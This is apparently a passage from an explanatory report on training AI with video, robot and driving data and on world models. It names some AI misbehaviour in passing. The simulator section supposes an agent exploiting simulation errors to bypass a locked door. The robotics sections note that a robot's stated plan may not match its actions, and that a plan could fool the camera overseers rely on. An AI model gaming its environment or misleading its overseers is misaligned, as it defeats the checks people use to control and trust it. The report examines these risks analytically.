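At w = 1, the caption has its ordinary influence. Developers often set w several times higher, which makes the videos follow the caption more closely but reduces their variety.

This training takes a lot of compute. An hour of video in the example above is 720 clips, or 78 million tokens. With the same compute, a network of the same size could train on about 62 million words of text, while a narrator talking through the whole hour would say about 9,000. A million hours of video would come to 78 trillion tokens, five times as many as in the text Meta used to train Llama 3. Developers reduce the compute by doing much of the training at low resolution, but a realistic generator still needs far more tokens per hour of video than a model that samples one frame a second.

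### From video to a simulated world

A generator like this produces a whole clip at once, so nobody can intervene halfway through. An interactive simulator generates a little at a time and takes the user's latest action as another input:

next frame = prediction from (earlier frames, description of the world, latest action)

To simulate a world that responds to actions, a network needs to know which actions led to which frames, but most online video has no record of the actions. Google DeepMind's first Genie model, published in 2024, inferred them from gameplay videos. One network compared neighbouring frames and chose one of eight codes, and another predicted the later frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so they came to represent what couldn't be predicted from the earlier frames, which was mostly the player's move. If this works on ordinary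 footage, developers could get something close to interaction data from videos that weren't recorded for that purpose.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe a system that generates a world from a written description and lets users move through it at 24 frames a second. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather. Parker-Holder and Fruchter don't say what footage the system was trained on. Genie 3 builds no three-dimensional map. It keeps places consistent by referring back to frames it generated up to about a minute, or 1,440 frames, earlier. Small inaccuracies accumulate because each new frame depends on earlier ones, so the worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes.

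Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and speech, and it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still lists most of Genie 3's weaknesses. Details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions or after several edits, and interactions among several independent characters are still hard to simulate.

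### Testing Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

The most ambitious claim for video generators is that they will become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues made this case in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), using Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind, where they work. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and looked for the answer in the eight-second video it produced. To solve a maze, for example, Veo had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

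The study covered 18,384 videos. For each of 62 tasks, ranging from tracing edges to rolling a burrito, the researchers generated twelve videos and judged the results themselves. They measured seven more tasks systematically, with up to ten attempts per problem. The table shows some of the best-of-ten results. Scores for edges and objects run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
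| Trace the edges in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised system |
| Colour each object separately | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Line up all the animals in a picture | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solve a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 2 came out only about half a year before Veo 3, so the improvement was fast. But the maze score counts a success if any of the ten attempts works. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 14% per attempt would be enough to produce it:

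1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ = 0.78

Veo 2 would need a success rate of only 1.5% per attempt to reach its score. Mazes differ in difficulty, so the true average success rates per attempt are probably higher, but a user who asks once and can't check the answer should not expect 78%. Veo 3 also did worse than guessing on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object. In other tests, it failed to show how to fold laundry or get a sofa through a small door.

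Some of the answers may have come from a language model. Google's service uses one to rewrite a user's instructions before passing them to Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably explains the solved Sudokus, so they treat the rewriter and the generator as a single system. They also gave the images for mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot-navigation task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not solve them reliably. The rewriter therefore probably didn't solve those tasks alone, but this test doesn't show how much the rewritten instructions helped. The wording clearly mattered, since the success rates of the best and worst prompts for completing random symmetrical patterns differed by 64 percentage points on a single attempt.

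Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound, because a better prompt might reveal more ability. They compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, which was also expensive to run and worse than specialised systems at many tasks. They say the cost of running language models has since fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a given level of performance. But a fall in running costs wouldn't make it cheaper to train on an hour of video.

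### Measuring physical correctness

Wiedemer and colleagues left physics out of their systematic tests because benchmarks for it already existed, including Physics-IQ, which three of them had helped to create. To build it, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 short experiments twice each from three angles. In one, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow, and in another, a row of dominoes has a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

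The scoring compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. To compare where things move, it divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where at least one does. If a real ball and a generated ball each sweep across 100 squares of the picture and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. Two real recordings of the same experiment have an average overlap of 0.68, so the generated video gets 0.43 ÷ 0.68, or 63% of what is achievable. The other measures work similarly, and two real recordings would score 100 overall.

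In a January 2025 test of physical understanding in eight video models, Google's VideoPoet scored highest with 29.5 and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the fake from a pair of videos, identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Another model, Runway Gen 3, produced a sharp and detailed video in which someone lowers a burning match into water and a lit candle appears. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, but that is too strong, because with only eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

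Physics-IQ also measures how well a model follows instructions. Sora, for example, lost points for cutting to other shots. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear descriptions in 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring and gave every test equal weight. The table adds scores from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) for a 16-billion-parameter model with extra training meant to make its videos more physically plausible.

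| System | Input | Original score | Verified score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoPoet, published January 2025 | Video | 29.5 | |
| Sora, published January 2025 | One image | 10.0 | |
| Sora 2, October 2025, original prompts | One image | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Sora 2, April 2026, original prompts | One image | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Sora 2, April 2026, rewritten prompts | One image | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Physical Registry model, October 2026 | One image | 43.0 | 43.6 |
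| Physical Registry model, October 2026 | Video | 45.6 | 45.1 |

The newest scores are well above those of early 2025, but still less than half of what a repeated experiment gets. The Physical Registry model scored higher on where things move (58) than on where and when they move (38). Rädsch and colleagues retested Sora 2 and confirmed that it had become much worse since October 2025, but they don't know why. Better prompts then raised its score by more than ten points, partly by stopping unwanted camera movement.

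Developers now train models to do well on this benchmark, so some of the recent progress may not carry over to other physical situations. The benchmark also treats one recording as the correct outcome, so it can penalise other physically possible outcomes. It doesn't check whether quantities such as energy stay constant.

### Does realistic video show understanding?

People who expect video generators to become general systems argue that a network has to represent something about gravity to predict the next frame of a falling cup, just as a network has to learn grammar to predict text. They compare the physical errors that video generators made in 2025 to the nonsense that early language models wrote, and they expect more data and larger networks to reduce these errors. Motamed and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this despite the models' low scores, because most of the models already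 got some of the experiments right.

LeCun rejected the argument when OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024. He said that a video generator only has to produce one of many believable videos, while a planning system has to predict what a particular action will do in a particular place. The second task is much harder, and realistic video is poor evidence that a model can do it. Sora's results on Physics-IQ fit this view, as does the failure of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos in robot tests by Assran and colleagues.

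The objection applies less directly to Genie, because an interactive simulator does predict the results of actions. But those predictions can be wrong, and Google DeepMind presents Genie with recordings and lists of limitations, without a score for how often a simulated action has the same result as the real one would.

Learning from recordings alone also makes it hard to tell causes from correlations. In most footage, umbrellas open when it rains, so a network could predict rain from umbrellas without learning which causes which. If a user then opens an umbrella in a simulated street, the simulator might start a shower. A child can learn that umbrellas don't cause rain by opening one indoors. The actions Genie infers from footage may give a network some of the same information, but they include only what the people filmed chose to do, and people rarely do things just to see what happens.

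Errors that grow over time are a more practical problem. A language model can reread its own reasoning, but there is nothing to check a simulated world against. If a door vanishes while the user looks away, the later frames are consistent with a world that never had the door. An agent trained in such a world could learn to exploit this, for example by looking away from a locked door until the lock disappears. Short sessions limit these errors but rule out tasks that take an hour.

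None of these arguments shows that video prediction has a fixed limit. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested how scaling affects predictions of simple simulated collisions and falling balls. Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data, larger models and more data made the predictions almost perfect. Outside that range, scaling didn't fix the errors. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. Real footage is far more varied, so fewer situations fall outside it, but a planner often has to consider actions that nobody has filmed.

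### Where language enters

Video generators also depend on language, both in their training captions and in their prompts. Most online clips have poor descriptions or none, so OpenAI trained a captioning model to write detailed ones for Sora's whole training set. It also used a GPT model to expand users' short prompts into the same style. A generator trained this way learns which differences between scenes matter partly from the details another model included in the captions.

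With the original Physics-IQ prompt for a rubber duck sitting still on a table, one generator added a hand that reached in to touch the duck. When Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, they added an instruction that the scene contains only what the prompt describes. They also avoided negative instructions such as "no camera movement", because many models handle these badly.

Genie 4 uses language models as part of its simulator. Google says that Gemini Omni, from its general Gemini family, anchors the look and behaviour of the simulated world, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that keeps events coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash can also watch the scene, check whether each step has happened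 and change the plan if it hasn't.

This makes long events more orderly, but some of the cause and effect then comes from the captions. One of Google's showcase prompts describes a robot arm dispensing liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Following that prompt is useful for making a film, but a robot practising in the simulated lab would learn something false about liquids.

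Researchers also use other models to choose among generated videos. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compares several ways of picking the best of 16 candidates for each Physics-IQ experiment. Some use a multimodal language model to judge whether each video is physically plausible. Another uses the prediction error of V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's principles, although he considers this kind of generator a mistake.

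### Depth inside an image generator

Scores can't show whether a generator represents a scene in terms that people would recognise. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg investigated this in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that removes noise from latents as video generators do. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity as it generated pictures, to predict how far away each part of the scene was and whether it belonged to the main object or the background.

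The probes could recover both, though the generator had trained on flat images without any depth measurements. The information appeared early in the process, when the picture still looked mostly like noise. When the researchers changed the internal activity to move the main object, the finished picture changed to match, so the network was using this information to draw the scene.

Depth and objects are human concepts, so the experiment is a small success for the kind of translation Christiano and colleagues want. It worked because another program could supply depth labels for training the probes. Nobody has such labels for facts that people can't check, such as those in the vault example. The experiment also used still images, so it couldn't test for concepts that involve time, such as speed or cause.

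Other evidence suggests that generators categorise things differently from people in some ways. Kang and colleagues found that their models matched new scenes to training examples by colour first, then by size and speed, and by shape last. A person predicting a collision would ignore colour. When Motamed and colleagues gave the generator Lumiere a video of a red pool table to continue, it immediately turned the table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

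Some of these habits come from how people film. Veo 3 separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one, perhaps because so much footage uses green screens. A video generator therefore seems to learn some concepts that any observer of the physical world might form, such as depth. It also seems to learn the vocabulary of its captions and the conventions of human film-making, which would be a poor guide to physics.

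### What developers use these models for

Google sells Veo as a video-making service. Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can explore and remix worlds in *Project Genie*, and they will get Genie 4 after a preview for selected testers. Investors expect more uses. For example, The Indian Express reports that the chip company AMD bought World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's world-model company, for $8.2 billion. But in *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), TechTalks doubted that such expensive models would have valuable applications soon. Two minutes of consistency is also still short for a game.

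Developers also want to train agents in simulated worlds. When it announced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of agents that act in a physical or virtual space. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, in Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results without being given the goal. They tested whether the two systems work together, and published no figures on whether practice in Genie made SIMA better elsewhere. The Free Press Journal, relying on Wikipedia, reported in *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* that the self-driving company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build its own driving simulator.

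If this use grows, it could change the training mix quickly. At 78 million tokens an hour, 129,000 hours of simulated experience would equal a 10-trillion-token text collection in size. But the token count would be a poor measure of what the agent learned, since an agent rewarded for reaching a goal doesn't have to predict every frame.

Google has gone furthest in combining video generation with a general model, by building Genie 4 on Gemini Omni. Even there, the reasoning models plan in language and the simulator shows what happens. This fits the view that language will remain the base. The division of labour could weaken if a simulator became reliable enough for the planner to learn from its predictions without checking them.

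## Robots and cars

The robot controllers of 2026 learned mostly from recordings of real movement, though robots may one day practice cheaply in simulated worlds. Developers disagree about what, if anything, to combine with those recordings. Most start from a language model and some from a video generator, while the company Generalist AI starts from physical data alone. Comparing their results shows what a machine that works in the physical world gains from text.

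### A language model that outputs movements

A vision-language-action model is a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, usually with a language backbone. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, surveyed 89 works and traced the name to RT-2, a Google system that wrote its movements as text tokens. Among later systems, the π series from the robotics company Physical Intelligence is well documented. As Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe it, a controller of this kind works as follows:

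1. An image encoder turns patches of each camera picture into tokens. The instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bin", becomes text tokens, and the robot's joint positions become further tokens.
2. PaliGemma, a vision-language model that Google trained on text and images, processes all these tokens together. It is the language backbone and has about 3 billion parameters.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's internal features and outputs a chunk, meaning a short sequence of future movements.
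4. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Physical Intelligence could have left out the action expert and let the backbone write movements as tokens, as RT-2 did, but this is slow. If a two-armed robot needs 14 joint values 50 times a second, a model that gives each value its own token has to write 700 tokens for one second of movement. A compression scheme called FAST reduces the count, but the model still takes about 750 milliseconds to write one second of movement on a powerful desktop graphics card.

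The action expert instead produces a whole chunk of actions at once by removing noise, much as Tong and colleagues' model generated images, and needs only a few steps. This way, π0, the first model in the series, can update its movements ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for models that write tokens. Its robot data came from about 10,000 hours of people operating robots by remote control.

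### How robot training can damage the backbone

Driess and colleagues found that adding an action expert in the ordinary way makes a robot worse at following instructions. When they told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in the bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. They think this happens because training adjusts the backbone as well as the expert in response to the expert's errors. These errors are large at first because the expert starts with random parameters, and the adjustments overwrite some of what the backbone had learned from text and images.

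Freezing the backbone would protect it, but a model with a frozen backbone scored 0% in a shirt-folding test. The backbone, PaliGemma, had never trained on robot data, and its features were not good enough to control a robot.

Driess and colleagues propose a solution called knowledge insulation. The backbone learns from robot data by writing movements as FAST tokens, and it also keeps training on ordinary tasks, such as captioning images. The action expert reads the backbone's features, but its errors no longer change them. This adds about 20% to the compute for each training step, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. The insulated model also followed instructions better, though Driess and colleagues say it is still far from perfect, because it sometimes does what usually happens in the recordings instead of what the person asked.

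The evidence for better overall performance is weaker. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the token-writing version scored 0.45. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a controller for scientific laboratories, reports similar damage when errors from the action expert reached the backbone. The model became worse at following instructions and finding rare instruments in a picture.

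Web data mainly helps a robot recognise things. Driess and colleagues had a robot put objects it had never handled into a drawer, and found that continued training on images and text was particularly important for choosing the right object. Physical Intelligence found much the same with π0.5. According to Kadam and Parsa, web data mostly helped π0.5 with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and other buildings mattered more for work in unfamiliar homes.

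A language backbone can also help a robot plan. When researchers trained OpenVLA, an open controller, to write out its plan and the positions of objects before moving, its success rate rose by 28 percentage points without any new robot data. But Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some controllers with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Generalist's physical data

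Generalist AI trains its models on recordings of physical work, and said in April 2026 that it had trained its latest model "from scratch" on them. People make the recordings by wearing devices on their hands while they do ordinary jobs. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of such data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

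Generalist says that GEN-0 follows a scaling law. With D for the amount of pretraining data, and D꜀ and α for constants fitted to each task:

prediction error = (D꜀ ÷ D)^α

Under this law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, ten times the data would cut it by 21% and a hundred times by 37%. The error measures how far the model's predicted movements are from recorded ones after further training on the task, so the law doesn't directly predict how often a robot succeeds. In Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining did succeed more often. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while one with 7 billion kept improving.

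GEN-1 followed in April 2026 with more than half a million hours. Generalist AI published these success rates for three tasks, where each pretrained model had about an hour of robot data per task:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

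The step from the first column to the second is good evidence that recordings of human hands can prepare a model to control a robot. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist roughly doubled the amount of data but also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and improved the way the model runs. The company measured all of these results itself, and says some of the other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

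Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that can copy a task from a single recording of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and working zips. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, its success rate rose to 83%. In one experiment, the model had been trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, it swept with that, and when given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

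Generalist's results show that a robot can become reliable at simple manual jobs without a language backbone, but they are weaker evidence of what the company lost by leaving it out. GEN-1.5 accepts language as an input, but in its main tests the company shows the model a demonstration instead of giving it a written instruction. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, asked a robot to pick a named object out of several. A fair comparison would give new instructions in words to models with and without a language backbone, and neither company has published such a test.

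### First-person video of people

Recording your own hands costs far less than operating a robot. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* describes a start-up that puts head cameras on gig workers and a company that offers to clean apartments for free if it can film the work. Rhoda AI, which raised $450 million, trains on public online videos.

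In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers pretrained models on five amounts of first-person video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The error in predicting human movements fell by a constant amount each time the hours doubled, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.9983). That pattern has to break down eventually, because the error would otherwise become negative. A power law like Generalist's never reaches zero, but the two curves can look much alike over a 20-fold range, so extrapolating either one to millions of hours is risky.

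*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites two stronger claims from other researchers. HumanScale found that human data can prepare a robot model better than the same number of hours of robot data. Dyna-2 extended pretraining to one million hours of human video and still reported gains.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, keeping the robot data fixed and varying the human video from 1% to 100% of their collection. Filtering had reduced that collection from about 18,000 hours of raw footage to about 1,850 hours. They gave the same data to a controller with a language backbone and to one with a video backbone.

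Training on a hundred times as much human video cut both models' error in predicting where the robot's wrist should go by 10 to 20%. It didn't consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or where the fingertips should go. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much for those details to transfer, and that the estimates of people's hand positions are imprecise. After further training on a simulated humanoid robot, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8% for the language backbone and from 39.6 to 45.4% for the video backbone. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

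The variety of the footage and the detail of its captions mattered more than the number of hours. Models trained on footage from only one source made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount from several sources. Detailed captions also worked better than two-word ones, even though the models were learning to predict movements, so this kind of physical data is more useful when it comes with language.

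### Controllers built on video generators

A world-action model is a robot controller that predicts future video as well as the robot's movements. Developers usually build one by adapting a video generator. Supporters of this approach say that captioned photographs teach a model what things are but not how they move.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero at Nvidia from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, and about 500 hours of robot recordings. The training splits the problem of controlling the robot into two parts:

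P(video, movements | past frames, instruction) = P(video | past frames, instruction) × P(movements | video)

The first part is ordinary video prediction, most of which Wan2.1 had already learned. The robot data is needed mostly for the second part, working out which movements would produce the predicted video. After each chunk of movements, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors don't build up as they do in Genie's simulated worlds.

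Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with controllers built on language backbones, including π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. They trained every model on the same robot recordings, though the official versions of the competitors had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Every test used unfamiliar places and objects. The progress score includes credit for partly completed tasks.

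| Test | DreamZero | Best language-backbone model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-armed robot, tasks in the training data, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single-arm robot, new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| Single-arm robot, new tasks, complete success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The advantage in progress is large, but the last row compares nine successes with five, from 40 attempts per model. DreamZero did no better than the others on folding shirts and clearing tables after extra training on those tasks. Its advantage seems greatest on tasks with little data. Nvidia also ran the comparison itself, using varied recordings chosen to suit its method. In the EgoStudy comparison, the video backbone led by only 1.6 points with all the data, although it had more than three times as many parameters as the language backbone.

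DreamZero's ability to learn from video alone matters more for the training mix. Twelve minutes of video of people doing the new tasks, with no separate data on their movements, raised its progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. Those figures are uncertain by 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the size of the gain is unclear. If the result holds up, any video of people working could become useful for training robots, as Assran and colleagues hoped with V-JEPA 2.

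A video backbone is slow, however. DreamZero first needed 5.7 seconds to plan each chunk, and the team cut this to 150 milliseconds with software changes and a data-centre chip. Other researchers keep the video model out of the robot. *W2A* (2026) uses it only as a teacher during training. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) presents a recipe for training a robot model to anticipate future observations. The recipe applies to backbones pretrained on image generation, on images alone, or on images and text. After training, the robot doesn't generate any video.

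*World Pilot* (2026) combines the two designs by feeding a video model's predictions into a controller with a language backbone. It also repeats LeCun's objection to predicting every detail of an image.

The video-based designs also use language. In *Faster-WAM* (2026), the instruction reaches the robot through the video backbone. DreamZero has a frozen text encoder, and Wan2.1 generates videos from written prompts. A model with a video backbone has learned about motion from video, but it still depends on text to learn what a person wants.

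### How large the collections are

The next table converts several collections to tokens at the earlier rate of 921,600 an hour, which assumes one camera and one frame a second. The last column compares each total with Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the stock of public text.

| Collection | Hours | Tokens | Share of the text stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamZero's recordings | 500 | 0.5 billion | 0.0002% |
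| π0's robot data | 10,000 | 9 billion | 0.003% |
| Human video for GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 | 18 billion | 0.006% |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 249 billion | 0.08% |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 461 billion | 0.15% |
| Dyna-2's human video | 1,000,000 | 922 billion | 0.31% |

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so even a million hours of first-person video would be a small part of a frontier model's training data. Added to 15 trillion tokens of text, the video would make up about 6% of the total. At 24 frames a second, GEN-0's data alone would come to 6 trillion tokens.

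The collections are growing quickly. π0 used about 10,000 hours in late 2024, and a year later Generalist had 27 times as many, though of a cheaper kind. In November 2025 the company said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and that the pace was increasing. Its total rose by at least 230,000 hours over the next five months, or about 10,500 a week, so any acceleration by April was slight. At that rate, Generalist would need about 19 more years to reach 10 trillion tokens. If its collection kept multiplying by 1.85 every five months, as it did between the two announcements, it would take about two years.

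The first path seems more likely for any company that has to pay people to wear devices. Growth would be faster if ordinary video became useful for training robots, or if robots recorded their own experience as they worked.

### Driving

Self-driving cars record data as they drive, so they show what happens when physical data is plentiful. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver and that it works with exabytes of data.

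The token count depends on the cars' speed. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, the cars would take 10 million hours to drive 200 million miles. One camera would then produce 9.2 trillion tokens at the usual rate, about the size of a large text set in 2024. Ten cameras would produce 92 trillion, nearly a third of the estimated text stock, before counting the laser and radar data.

An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, about 870 times LeCun's 2024 estimate of the visual data a four-year-old has received. This ratio overstates how much there is to learn, because raw recordings are much more redundant than signals in the optic nerve and cars record little besides roads. Even so, Waymo is the clearest example of a company that has the physical data LeCun says AI lacks.

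Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two main parts, a sensor fusion encoder and a vision-language model. The encoder combines camera, laser and radar data so the car can react quickly. Waymo trained the vision-language model using Gemini, then adjusted it with its own driving data. Both parts feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

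Waymo says it uses Gemini for its knowledge of situations that cars rarely meet. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the sensors may show an empty lane beside it, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Another of Waymo's examples is a police officer giving hand signals at a crash. Its cars may have recorded only a few such scenes in 200 million miles, while people have written a great deal about fires and police officers, so text can be a richer source of information about rare events than driving.

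The language model can't drive the car, though. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so its 2025 design uses one as an adviser. In 2024 its researchers had tried giving Gemini a larger role in EMMA, a single model built on Gemini that went from sensor data straight to a path for the car (Waymo, 2024).

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, because its approach needs more sensors and more checking.

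A system like Waymo's is probably trained mainly on sensor data by token count, but the data it depends on varies with the situation. It relies on sensor logs to stay in lane and on Gemini to interpret a burning truck. Waymo's example fits poorly with both the view that enough physical data makes text unnecessary and the view that a language model needs only a little physical data on top.

### Whether robotics changes the general mix

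So far, knowledge has flowed mainly from general models to robots. Physical Intelligence started from PaliGemma, Waymo from Gemini, and the EgoStudy team from a language model and a video generator that others had built. These studies measured how well a general model helps a robot, but they didn't test whether robot data makes a general model better at writing, programming or reasoning. A frontier developer would want to know that before adding a lot of robot data.

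The need for speed also keeps robot models separate from frontier systems. A robot has to respond several times a second, while a frontier system can take minutes to answer. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent vision-language-action models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a newer group has fewer than one billion. Developers can work around this by splitting the model. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its backbone in a data centre and puts only the part that outputs movements on the robot. This makes the general model more useful to robots without requiring it to train mainly on robot data.

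Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo, so it has one of the world's largest stores of driving data. Yet Google reported no sensor logs in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. This is some evidence that having the data was not enough reason to use it, whether because of privacy or company boundaries or because Google judged that the logs wouldn't help.

General models might still add robotics as they added images, but robot data could remain a small share of their training data. If 1% were enough, as it was in Tong and colleagues' navigation tests, a general model would need a few hundred billion tokens of interaction data, an amount Generalist already has.

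Robotics therefore looks more likely to build on general models than to change what they train on. This view would be weaker if either physical data made a general model better at non-physical work, or a successor to GEN-1.5 could follow complicated written instructions as well as a controller with a language backbone does.

### What a robot's backbone implies for its concepts

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that the action expert in a controller like π0.5 receives camera images only through the backbone's features, so its link between words and objects comes entirely from the backbone. If the backbone represents spoons much as people do, the robot inherits that concept.

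The robot that picked up trash instead of a spoon shows that a robot can inherit a concept without using it. PaliGemma had presumably learned what a spoon is, but the robot's movements followed the patterns in its training recordings. Kadam and Parsa describe how π0.5 writes a short text subtask before it moves, which gives people a statement of its plan but doesn't guarantee that the movement follows from it. If someone asked such a robot what it was doing, the language part might give a sensible answer while the action expert did something else.

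Ye and colleagues found that the movements of DreamZero, a robot model with a video backbone, closely matched its predicted video, and that most failures came from mistakes in the video. A person could therefore check the robot's plan by watching the video before the robot acts, which may be easier than checking a list of joint angles. But a plan that would fool the camera would look fine in the video, as in Christiano and colleagues' vault thought experiment. People will also lose this check if developers drop video generation to make robots faster.

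Waymo requires its model to output objects, their attributes and a map of the road in terms people can understand. A separate safety program checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The model also keeps learned features that need not match any human category. Like the depth probes in the image generator, the human-readable outputs work only where correct labels are available, in this case for things like vehicles and lanes.

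A model trained only on physical data is the hardest to question. GEN-1.5 learned from people doing chores, so it probably represents actions such as unzipping or sweeping in ways people would recognise. Generalist AI reports that models it had trained only to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour as well. Such unplanned behaviour could be useful, but Generalist acknowledged with GEN-1 that it can also be a liability. When the goal comes from a demonstration instead of words, people can find out what the model took the goal to be only by watching what it does.

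## Reinforcement learning in digital environments

A robot can gather experience only as fast as it can move, but a program that writes code or proves theorems can make millions of attempts on a computer, and another program can often check whether each attempt worked. Records of a system's own attempts are therefore a third candidate for the main training material, alongside video and sensor data.

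### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict that experience will "dwarf" the human data that today's systems learn from. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind for many years and designed its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Sutton helped found the field.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman, because human text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered. It also argues that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Text that models generate by a fixed procedure doesn't solve this, because a system soon outgrows it. The data from a system's own experience remains useful as it improves, because a stronger system can attempt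 harder tasks.

The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to extend reinforcement learning to ordinary life, with agents that learn continuously for months or years. The reward would come from measured results instead of expert judgment, because an expert who only reads a cake recipe may reject one that people would enjoy. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

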